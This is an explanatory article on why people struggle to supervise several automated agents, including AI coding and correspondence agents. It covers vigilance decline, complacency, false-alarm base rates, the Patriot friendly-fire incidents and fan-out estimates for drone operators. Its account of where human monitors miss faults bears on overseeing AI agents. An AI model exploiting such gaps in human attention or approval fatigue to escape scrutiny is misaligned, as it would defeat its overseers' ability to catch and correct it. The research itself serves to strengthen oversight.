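# Why people struggle to supervise several automated agents at once: detecting faults, stepping in and changing goals

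## What a supervisor of several automated agents has to do

An automated agent is a machine or program that pursues a goal for some time without help, such as a drone, a robotaxi or an AI program that writes software. The supervisor sets the goal, monitors the work and steps in when something goes wrong, but does not do the work directly. Engineers and psychologists first studied this role in aircraft, power stations and chemical plants. Today one person often supervises several agents, any of which may need attention at any moment.

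Trevor Wischnewsky, a remote pilot for the drone company Flytrex, is responsible for up to ten delivery drones at once over Dallas, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review profile in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). He monitors them from an operations centre rather than steering them, using data from GPS, lasers and other sensors, and coordinates with rival companies' drones in the same airspace. Weather is the most common hazard. Once, the wind picked up seconds after a drone had taken off, and he brought it back.

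Blanks explains in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery* that the pilots at Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, watch the missions, the weather and other air traffic, and respond to alerts. They have no joystick or camera feed. The navigation system plans the route that each drone follows, and checks its own health.

Regulators have allowed much larger numbers under tighter conditions. From late May to the end of August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration let a single Wing pilot operate up to 50 drones, but only in areas closed to everyone except participants. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) required a live display of eight readings for each drone, including altitude, ground speed, battery condition and radio link strength. With 50 drones, that makes 400 values, more than anyone can follow, so the pilot depends on alerts. The FAA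 also required alerts for degraded performance, a lost link, an intruder, or a drone that has left its permitted area.

### Supervisory control

Much of the vocabulary for this kind of work comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Toward a General Model of Supervisory Control* (1976), he described a person who divides attention among several displays and occasionally sends new programs to a computer, which continuously controls a physical process. He called this supervisory control. Unlike in ordinary remote control, the computer measures what is happening, acts and measures again without waiting for the person.

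The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explained in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, their report of an expert workshop. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results. This saves the manager a great deal of work, but someone who relies on summaries cannot know everything that is going on. Sheridan and Hennessy added that a supervisor might be unable to weigh all the relevant facts even with full access to them. They wanted systems to present only the information needed for a particular decision and to lay out the likely results of the alternatives.

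Sheridan's *Automation* divides the supervisor's work into six functions. Planning is deciding what the machines should do. Programming is putting that plan into a form the computer can carry out. Some writers call this teaching or instructing, and with an AI agent it means configuring and prompting. Monitoring is watching the automatic operation to see whether it is satisfactory. Diagnosing is working out what has gone wrong, and intervening is interrupting the automatic operation to deal with the problem. Learning is using experience to improve the next plan.

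These functions run at different speeds. Sheridan and Hennessy, who used a five-step version with no separate step for diagnosis, described them as nested loops. The supervisor watches and makes small adjustments from moment to moment. Less often, the supervisor intervenes and then gives the computer new instructions. Learning, which changes the plan, takes longest.

A human supervisor does not have to perform every function. Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out that in nuclear plants, electronic circuits trigger the emergency systems in extreme conditions, while the operators take the follow-up actions and manage milder failures entirely. Designers decide which functions stay with the person, and they have decided differently in different industries.

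### Detecting faults, intervening and changing goals

Once the agents are working, the supervisor has three main jobs, each involving more than one of Sheridan's functions.

Fault detection is noticing that an agent has failed, is drifting or is doing the wrong thing. It covers monitoring and the beginning of diagnosis. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, break monitoring into three conditions that can fail separately: a sign of the fault must be available, the supervisor must notice it, and they must interpret it correctly. If a drone's battery is low, the first condition fails when the drone never transmits the reading, the second may fail when the reading is on a crowded screen, and the third fails when the pilot blames a bad sensor. The supervisor also needs to know what correct behaviour looks like, since a drone flying north is at fault only if it should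 be going somewhere else. The sign must also come early enough for the supervisor to act. Detecting faults requires little authority beyond access to the data.

Intervention is stepping in to stop, correct or recover an agent after a fault or a request for help. It combines diagnosing with what Sheridan calls intervening, and authority matters much more here. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the person has permission to act, the skill to do it, the willingness to take responsibility and a correct understanding of the situation. They also ask whether any available action would address the risk, and what effort and trade-offs it would involve. When the wind rose over Dallas, the Flytrex pilot had the easy and obvious option of bringing the drone home. A Wing pilot whose drone sits badly on its charging pad can't fix the problem from the control room and must send a colleague to the site. Pilots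 also have far less time to act when a drone is losing height than when it is parked.

Reprogramming objectives means changing what agents are trying to achieve while they are already at work. The supervisor has to return to planning and programming mid-run, even if no agent has a fault. For example, if a rescue helicopter needs the airspace over a neighbourhood, ten delivery drones that are working properly now have the wrong goal. Their readings won't show this, so the supervisor has to learn it from another source. The supervisor has to understand the purpose of the whole operation and needs time to work out how a change for one agent affects the others. They also need the authority to prioritise one delivery over another, which their employer may not have given them.

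Sheridan and Hennessy counted stopping one task and starting another as a form of intervening. However, it is useful to distinguish rescuing a faulty agent, which requires detailed knowledge of that agent's condition, from redirecting healthy agents, which requires knowledge of the whole operation. A person may be good at one and poor at the other, and a display may likewise support only one of them well.

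### Situation awareness

All three jobs depend on what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. Mica Endsley's 1988 definition gives it three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a cook with several pans on the stove perceives that a lid is rattling, comprehends that the rice is boiling too hard, and projects that it will burn before the sauce is ready. Someone who has just walked into the kitchen hears the same rattle but does not know when the rice went on or how much water is left.

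An alarm in a control room immediately alerts the supervisor to a problem (perception). Understanding the problem (comprehension) and predicting what will happen next (projection) take longer and require information beyond the alarm. Changing goals is the most demanding task because the supervisor has to predict what will happen with every agent the change affects.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

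The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of why people in this position are so often unprepared in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued from what was then known about skill, memory and attention, and ran no experiment of her own.

A designer who regards people as unreliable automates everything a machine can do and leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could think how to automate. The operator has to check that the automatic system is working, and take over or call someone more experienced when it is not.

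Taking over requires skills that automation has stopped the operator from using. Practised operators bring a process to a new setting with few actions, while unpractised ones overshoot and correct, so the process swings around its target. Physical skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching may be a beginner again. Knowledge also fades, because people readily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, so they ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

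The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. It takes time to build up the predictions and decisions they had ready for use, and an operator who has to answer an alarm quickly doesn't have that time. People who have only been watching take over more slowly and less well, which researchers now call the out-of-the-loop problem.

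A supervisor also has to keep watching the agents. Bainbridge held, citing earlier work on vigilance, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. If alarms take over the watching, someone still has to notice when the alarm system fails. People are less likely to notice after a long record of good service, because they stop checking a machine that has always worked. Researchers call this complacency when people check less often than the real fault rate warrants. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, because a person can copy figures without taking them in.

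Even a perfectly attentive operator would struggle to supervise an automated system. The owners installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than a person, so no one can check those decisions step by step in real time. The operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable, and that judgement may not be reliable if people weren't good enough at making the decisions themselves. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled.

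Bainbridge suggested that operators of automated processes run them by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators if that isn't possible, and that designers make failures of the automatic systems obvious. She argued that a reliable automatic response, not the operator, must handle failures that unfold within seconds. If no such response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

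Writers on AI have taken up the argument with little change. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies it to AI agents, arguing that oversight matters most in the rare cases for which automation leaves people least prepared. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) agree that monitoring is the supervisor's weakest function and propose moving effort away from it. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour. Approving every item would defeat the agent's purpose, so they say its owner should set rules and limits beforehand, specify when the agent must stop and ask, and inspect its records afterwards. These measures are sensible, but rules written in advance work best against problems that somebody foresaw, and a person must still be ready to answer when the agent stops to ask.

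### From one agent to many

Bainbridge's operator had to understand a single plant, but a supervisor of several agents must also decide which one to watch. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats overseeing many AI agents as a problem of allocating scarce human attention, in which the supervisor has to judge which agents deserve scrutiny and which behaviour warrants stepping in. While the supervisor deals with one agent, the others go unwatched, and after each switch the supervisor has to work out what the next agent is doing and why. Researchers have tried to estimate the fan-out, which is the largest number of agents one person can supervise effectively.

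Better agents can still leave a supervisor under pressure, because an organisation that trusts its agents gives each person more of them to supervise. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that higher autonomy can let one person supervise more agents while leaving less time to intervene.

Several agents can also need help at the same time. Suppose each agent needs help 5 per cent of the time and their problems are unrelated. With two agents, both need help at once 0.25 per cent of the time. With ten agents, two or more need help at once about 9 per cent of the time, and with 50 agents, about 72 per cent. In practice, problems often share a cause and occur together. Strong wind may disrupt all ten of a pilot's drones, so that a pilot who had nothing to do a minute earlier has ten decisions to make.

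Bainbridge's reasoning implies one advantage of supervising several agents, which is that the supervisor gets more practice. She observed that operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of experience in controlling and thinking about the process. If each agent needs help once in ten working days, a supervisor of one agent gets too little practice to stay skilled, while a supervisor of ten handles about one case a day. That should preserve the skills for common problems, but it helps much less with a failure that no agent has shown before.

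Finally, agents can affect one another. Sheridan and Hennessy noted that a system grows more complex as its parts become more tightly coupled, and that a supervisor can find it very hard to work out the state of such a system in abnormal conditions. One defence is to keep the agents separate. As a condition of Wing's 50-drone flights, the FAA required that a failure in one drone not interfere with any other. Agents that work on parts of the same task cannot be separated as cleanly. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* includes a scenario in which several software agents each optimise their own part of a problem. The outputs are each valid but are incompatible when combined, so a supervisor who checks the agents one at a time will miss the conflict.

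## Laboratory studies of people watching automation for faults

A supervisor can miss a fault that is in plain view. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth built an experiment for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know how long a radar operator on anti-submarine patrol could keep an effective watch. Researchers have since asked the same question about people who watch automation, who have a reason to look away when the machine has been reliable.

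### The decline of vigilance

Mackworth described his test in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved round a blank clock face in equal steps, one a second. Twelve times each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a key. The test lasted two hours. On average, people missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26 per cent in the second. After that they got only slightly worse, missing 28 per cent in the last half-hour.

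The jumps were easy to see for anyone expecting one, so poor eyesight does not explain the decline. Mackworth found that people kept up their early performance if they alternated half an hour on watch with half an hour of rest, or if they heard after each jump whether they had caught it.

Later researchers found that watchers get worse for more than one reason. They may become less able to tell a double jump from a single one. They may also see as well as before but want stronger evidence before pressing the key, because they have learned that double jumps are rare. In that case, they make fewer false reports as well as fewer correct ones. The ability to tell signals from other events declines most when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a remembered standard, as on Mackworth's clock. Displaying the normal value beside the current one should therefore help.

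### Complacency in a flight simulator

Mackworth's watchers had one display and no other work. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulation, who did other tasks while a computer did the watching for them. The main experiment, with 24 people, had already appeared in a report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992).

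Each person had three tasks. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level. The computer handled the third task, watching four temperature and pressure gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer moved away from the middle of its gauge. Usually a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key.

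For half the participants, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught either 14 of the 16 faults (87.5 per cent) or 9 (56.25 per cent) in every ten-minute block. For the other half, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions. The experimenters told participants to focus on the target and the fuel because the computer would look after the gauges. They also warned that the computer was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

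People whose computer varied in reliability caught about 82 per cent of the faults it missed, while people whose computer had constant reliability caught about 33 per cent. The gap was not statistically significant in the first ten minutes but was in every later block. The level of reliability made no significant difference, as people did about as badly with a constant computer that missed seven faults in ten minutes as with one that missed two. When the experimenters switched off the automatic monitoring for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still caught fewer faults than the variable group.

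Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. According to this idea, a person forms an opinion of a device when they first encounter it, and the opinion grows stronger each time the device behaves the same way. People have less chance to settle on an opinion of a computer whose reliability keeps changing.

In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch. They caught the faults the computer missed very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the computer's reliability was constant. People could therefore see the faults when nothing else competed for their attention. The faults were also easier to catch than the double jumps of Mackworth's clock, because a faulty pointer stayed off centre for up to ten seconds while a double jump was over at once. Someone supervising several agents can rarely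 watch one without distraction, because the others also need attention.

Some faults are harder to see than a misplaced pointer. In a companion experiment, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues automated one of the three tasks at a time and introduced small lapses in the computer's performance. When asked later what they had noticed, participants reported half the lapses in tracking the target, 40 per cent of those in watching the gauges and only 25 per cent of those in managing the fuel. In the fuel task, the computer switched off a pump too late, which a person could recognise only by knowing when the pump should have stopped. The experimenters did not ask after every block, so some people may have noticed a lapse and forgotten it.

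### Complacency or sensible checking

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed fault does not prove complacency. Someone watching several things can look at only one at a time, so even the best strategy will miss some faults. The best strategy also involves checking a machine only rarely if it seldom fails. Moray and Inagaki would call people complacent only if they checked less often than the best strategy required.

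In the gauge experiment, each fault lasted ten seconds, so a person who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch about a third of the faults, and one who glanced every 12 seconds would catch about 83 per cent. These figures assume evenly spaced, instantaneous glances, but they are close to the two groups' actual detection rates. Whether glancing every 30 seconds is too seldom depends on how much each glance worsens tracking and how much harm a missed fault does. The experimenters assigned no value to either, and they had told people to focus on the other two tasks.

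One result counts against the idea that people were checking sensibly. Of the computers whose reliability stayed constant, the less reliable one left people with three and a half times as many faults to catch, so they should have looked at the gauges more often. Apparently they did not, though there were probably only about six people at each constant level, too few to rule out a real difference. Other research suggests that people do adjust to reliability. *The Human Side of Automation*, a review for the US Army (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), cites work by Rovira and colleagues in which more reliable automation did more damage when it failed, as one would expect if people checked it less, whether out of laziness or good sense.

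Either explanation could also account for the variable group's advantage. Those people may not have formed a fixed opinion of the computer, or they may have reasoned that a machine whose performance keeps changing needs more frequent checks.

To distinguish complacency from sensible checking, an experimenter would have to record where people look, or which readings they open, as well as which faults they catch. The experimenter would also have to tell people how much a missed fault and a lost minute count against them, so that the best rate of checking can be calculated, and should then change the fault rate without warning. Sensible checkers would stay near the calculated rate and adjust as they discovered the change, while complacent ones would check too little and continue to do so as faults became common. Recording eye movements could also show when people look straight at a faulty reading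 but fail to notice it, a problem that looking more often may not fix.

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had a computer diagnose faults in a simulated life-support system and logged which readings people opened before accepting its diagnosis. They knew which readings a full check required. People who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked more of these readings than people who had only been told that the computer could be wrong. This result supports giving supervisors practice with failures. It only partly answers Moray's objection, because a full check takes time and may not always be worth it.

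People make errors even when contrary evidence is in front of them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for information oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), gave all participants in a flight task gauges that were always correct, and gave some a computerised aid as well. When the aid failed to mention certain events, people using it responded to 59 per cent of them, compared with 97 per cent for people without it. When the aid wrongly told people to act, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

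### Taking over after automation fails

Bainbridge had argued that people who have only been watching automation are poorly prepared to deal with a fault once they notice it. Endsley and Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends choices from stored rules. Participants' control ranged from making every decision alone to watching the program make them all. Then the program failed and everyone had to decide unaided.

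People who had relied on the program took longer to decide after it failed, and the delay was longest after full automation. People who had used full automation perceived the information on the screen about as well as the others but understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from working with the information to passively receiving it. A supervisor could therefore read a display correctly and still be slow to take over.

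A few minutes out of the loop probably isn't long enough to make people perform worse when they take back control. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues alternated ten minutes of manual work with ten minutes of automation and found no significant loss in performance when people returned to manual work. They cautioned that longer periods of automation might have a different effect.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). They ranked automation by how much of the job it took over, from gathering and analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness declined and people performed worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information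 to choosing actions. Drones, robotaxis and AI coding agents all choose actions, so their supervisors should expect good routine performance but difficulty recovering from failures.

Not every experiment follows this pattern. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a simulated control task with the work divided in different ways between them and the computer. They reported lower workload and had better situation awareness when the computer selected the option. Having the computer carry out the action helped most during normal operation but hurt recovery after a failure. The safest division of labour therefore seems to depend on the task, and designers have reason to test recovery directly instead of inferring it from how well people understand the display.

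One remedy is to give people the work back from time to time, much as Bainbridge suggested. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* describes an experiment with the same kind of flight simulation, in three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, some participants took over the engine gauges for ten minutes before the computer resumed. Afterwards, they caught more of the faults the computer missed than people who never took over. Handing back the gauges only to people who had been monitoring badly also worked. A supervisor of 50 agents could take over one at a time in this way, though not all of them at once.

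### Alarms that are mostly false

Supervisors of many agents depend on alarms, and even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the time if faults are rare.

Suppose that one supervisor has 50 agents, and each has one fault per 1,000 hours of work. The alarm catches 95 per cent of faults and sounds falsely in 2 per cent of the agent-hours without a fault. Fifty agents produce 50 agent-hours of work every hour:

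- Real faults: 50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.05 an hour, or one every 20 hours.
- Real alarms: 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 an hour, or one about every 21 hours.
- False alarms: 0.02 × 49.95 = 0.999 an hour, or about one every hour.
- Share of alarms that are real: 0.0475 ÷ (0.0475 + 0.999) = 0.045, or about 1 in 22.

In an eight-hour shift, the supervisor answers about eight false alarms and, more often than not, no real ones. Even catching every fault would raise the share of real alarms only from 1 in 22 to 1 in 21, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise it to about half. With a single agent, the share would still be 1 in 22, but a false alarm would come about every 50 hours instead of every hour.

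Parasuraman and Riley explain in *Humans and Automation* (1997) that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect or abandon automation. Designers often cause these false alarms by setting the balance between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the condition is. Making an alarm less sensitive would reduce false alarms but miss more faults, and the alarm in this example already misses one fault in 20, or one every 400 hours.

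Ignoring alarms can seem reasonable to a supervisor. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the supervisor spends about 110 minutes checking alarms for every real fault found. That is worthwhile if the fault would crash a drone, but not if the agent would soon have recovered by itself. Supervisors who see eight false alarms in a shift may also stop checking alarms closely. Approval fatigue, in which people approve an AI agent's requests with less and less scrutiny, is a similar problem.

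Experiments confirm that people respond less to unreliable alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave people a demanding main task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were real. Most people answered roughly the same proportion of alarms as were real. This is a poor strategy when the alarms look alike, because the ones people ignore are as likely to be real as the ones they answer. A supervisor who did the same with alarms that are real 1 time in 22 would discover only about 4 per cent of faults through the alarm system. But the experiment did not test such a low rate, and real supervisors know more about the possible consequences of ignoring a fault.

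False alarms can also do more harm than missed faults. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is leaving a system alone while the alarm is silent. Missed faults mainly reduced people's reliance, while false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance.

Air traffic controllers seem to be an exception. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts of possible collisions at American control centres. Nearly half were false, yet the study found little sign that controllers ignored the true ones or responded to them late. Controllers can see the aircraft converging on their own screens, and often act before the alert sounds. They can also understand a false alert when the two aircraft really are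 close together. This suggests that supervisors will tolerate false alarms better if they can quickly see why each one sounded, though tolerating them is much harder when only 1 alarm in 22 is real than when about half are.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied how well people feel they understand a hazard after an alarm sounds (*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*). Their 18 participants watched a simulated self-driving ground vehicle in some trials and a drone in others. After about ten seconds of normal travel, a sound announced the hazard, and up to three other vehicles or drones converged at 15 metres a second. These threats could come from eight positions around the ground vehicle, or from 14 positions at three heights around the drone. Participants used camera views, a vest that vibrated to indicate direction, or both.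 They completed three trials for each of the six combinations of vehicle and cue type. After every trial, they described the threats and rated their awareness and workload.

With cameras alone, the average awareness score was 21.3 for the ground vehicle and 16.0 for the drone. Workload rose from 4.7 to 5.4. The vest raised awareness of the drone's surroundings to 21.5, with or without the cameras, and did not significantly change workload. For the ground vehicle, the score was 23.7 with the vest alone and 25.5 with the vest and cameras.

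These results bear more on understanding a hazard than on noticing one, because the sound revealed every hazard. They are also self-ratings. Wang and colleagues did not analyse how accurately people described the threats, and they cite an earlier comparison in which this kind of rating was more closely related to confidence than to accurate knowledge. People who wore the vest with the screens off felt more aware than people who could see the scene. This may mean that a few clear vibrations are easier to understand than four camera views, or only that they make people feel more certain. Nobody had to watch two vehicles at once, so the experiment does not show whether vibrations from several agents would be as easy to follow.

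### Patriot crews in the 2003 Iraq war

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system had to catch the automated system's mistakes. They fired on 11 targets, nine of which were ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado, which the system had classified as a radar-homing missile, and a US Navy F/A-18, which it had classified as a ballistic missile. Three aircrew died. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that the crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire on the Tornado.

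John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of why its crews had been so unready. The general who requested it asked how anyone could be vigilant at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Patriot can run in a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only with an operator's approval, or an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the Army had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where it can mistake friendly aircraft for missiles. The Army at first advised against using the automatic mode, but came to trust it after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991.

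After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to add a human check by keeping the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. A tactical director in charge of several firing units ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the units were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and with no ballistic missile to intercept, its missile homed in on the F/A-18.

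The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the director had enough evidence to stop the missile after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information had not reached operator training. Crews practised fixed routines, and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions. The culture favoured reacting quickly and trusting the system without question.

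Unlike the people in the gauge experiment, who had been warned that the computer would miss faults, Patriot crews had little reason to suspect theirs, and with seconds to decide they could not easily have checked it. Hawley's account relies on documents, interviews and observation, and two incidents cannot show how often attentive crews would have caught the errors. It does show that a supervisor's unwarranted trust can begin with the organisation. Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. A senior member of the investigating team read it after the war and told him that it had predicted everything that happened.

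The most immediate remedy came from the Air Force, which had authority over Patriot units and barred their crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There were no more Patriot launches in that campaign. Hawley points out that this was partly luck, because there were no more ballistic missiles to stop and crews often have too little time to ask permission.

The Army later increased oversight of firing decisions and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach operators to question the system's classifications. It did not make training much longer, and crews still moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient. During a 2006 test of improved software and a new command centre, units again fired on friendly aircraft far too often. More than a decade after the war, Hawley wrote that such errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the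 script.

Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* similarly warns that the presence of an operator does not guarantee oversight of AI agents. Showing that people can supervise such agents would require experiments with operators as well as tests of the software.

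## One operator with four simulated drones

An organisation that wants one person to supervise several agents has to estimate how much attention each agent will take. In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Brigham Young University worked out a simple way to estimate how many robots one person could supervise. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then tested people with four simulated drones and concluded that the estimate was far too high, mainly because operators did not notice when a drone needed them.

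### Fan-out

The estimate starts from how a robot performs when its operator ignores it. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that drives in a chosen direction until it reaches a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. The longer its operator ignores it, the less progress it is likely to be making. Neglect time is how long the operator can leave the robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to that level.

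A robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention takes up a tenth of its operator's time, so one operator could in principle run ten of them. In general, if NT is the neglect time and IT is the interaction time, each robot takes up IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's time. Fan-out (FO), the estimated number of robots that one person can operate effectively, is the inverse of that fraction:

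FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain the same formula as the number of other robots the operator can help while the first one works alone, plus the first. With a neglect time of 540 seconds and an interaction time of 60 seconds, the operator can help nine others, for a total of ten robots.

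The formula assumes that the robots are identical and independent, so that no robot can do another's job or affect another's performance. It also assumes that the operator notices immediately when a robot needs help, and that two robots never need help at once. An operator with ten such robots would be busy all the time. Utilization, the share of time that an operator is busy, would therefore be 100 per cent. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when utilization was above 70 per cent. Staying within that limit would reduce the number of robots from ten to seven.

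A single ratio doesn't work if the robots differ, so Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can run alone for as long as the operator needs to help the others. For example, a robot that needs attention every two minutes doesn't fit into a team whose other robots need three minutes of the operator's time in total.

Designers can also raise fan-out without making the robots more useful. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time rises even though it gets less done. A more capable robot may run alone for longer but need much more complicated instructions. Operators who distrust a robot step in early, which shortens its neglect time in practice. Adding robots can also lengthen each interaction, because the operator has more to remember.

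Interaction time is hard to measure because much of it is spent thinking. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead measure fan-out and the time that robots stay active, then use the formula to calculate the effort of interacting with them. One way to measure fan-out directly is to give people more robots than they can use and count how many are working effectively at any moment.

### Measuring how long drones wait

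Cummings and Mitchell argued that the formula leaves out wait time, the period when a drone needs help but has not yet received it. They divided it into three parts. Queue wait occurs while the operator is busy with another drone. A second kind occurs when the operator has lost situation awareness and does not realise that the drone needs help. Interaction wait is the time the operator takes, after turning to the drone, to work out a solution and send the command.

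Interaction wait is already part of interaction time, so Cummings and Mitchell added only the queue wait and the unnoticed wait (together WT) to the formula:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each robot in the earlier example waits 60 seconds before the operator turns to it, fan-out falls from 10 to 540/(60 + 60) + 1 = 5.5.

To measure real waits, the researchers had 12 people supervise four identical drones on a simulated mission against enemy air defences. Nine were military officers or officer trainees, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated military drones. Each person had 90 to 120 minutes of training. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives a longer account of the experiment.

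The drones took off with a complete plan and flew themselves. The operator had a map on one screen and a schedule on another, and also answered questions from a simulated superior officer. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. A new target or threat might appear, a target might move to another drone's list, or a fault might force a drone to return to base. Most of these events gave working drones new goals, so the experiment tested changing goals as well as dealing with faults.

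Each person had one of four kinds of help with the schedule:

- **Table:** a text table listed each drone's targets, deadlines and expected arrival times.
- **Timeline:** coloured bars showed the same information for the next 15 minutes.
- **Timeline with advice:** the computer also highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once, and recommended changes such as moving a deadline.
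- **Timeline with management by exception:** the computer armed and fired the weapons itself, after giving the operator 30 seconds to veto each action.

In the first three groups, the operator had to give the commands to arm and fire.

On average, drones waited 81.5 seconds while the operator dealt with them, 35.0 seconds in a queue and 263.7 seconds because the operator had not noticed a problem. These averages appear to be totals for a half-hour session, since they roughly match the shares that Cummings and Mitchell report. Unnoticed problems caused 63 per cent of the waiting in the session with seven events and 72 per cent in the session with 13. Typically, an operator forgot to fire and left a drone circling over its target, or let a drone fly into a dangerous area.

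When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into their formula, the predicted number of drones one person could control fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the kind of help. For the group with scheduling advice, the results indicated that people could not effectively control even four drones.

Noticing that a drone needed a command was therefore the weakest part of the operators' work. Halving the unnoticed wait would have saved about 132 seconds a session, compared with about 41 seconds for halving the interaction wait. A better way to show which drone needed a command would have helped much more than a simpler way to send commands.

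Mitchell and colleagues also found that people whose drones waited longest unnoticed scored much lower on the mission (a correlation of −0.89). Part of this link comes from the scoring method, because a missed target lowered a person's score and the researchers also counted it as 30 seconds of waiting.

Some of the "unnoticed" waiting may have been deliberate, because the researchers used this category for any wait that did not fit the other two. In one of the harder sessions, an operator became confused about where to send a drone, gave up on its targets and left it circling for more than seven minutes. The drone missed its three remaining targets, but the operator managed two of the other drones well. Another overloaded operator tried to keep all four drones going and did badly with all of them, then did much better with three after giving up on the fourth's targets. Abandoning a drone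 can therefore be a sensible choice, and researchers cannot always tell from a log of mouse clicks whether an operator abandoned a drone or forgot about it.

### Advice that distracted the operators

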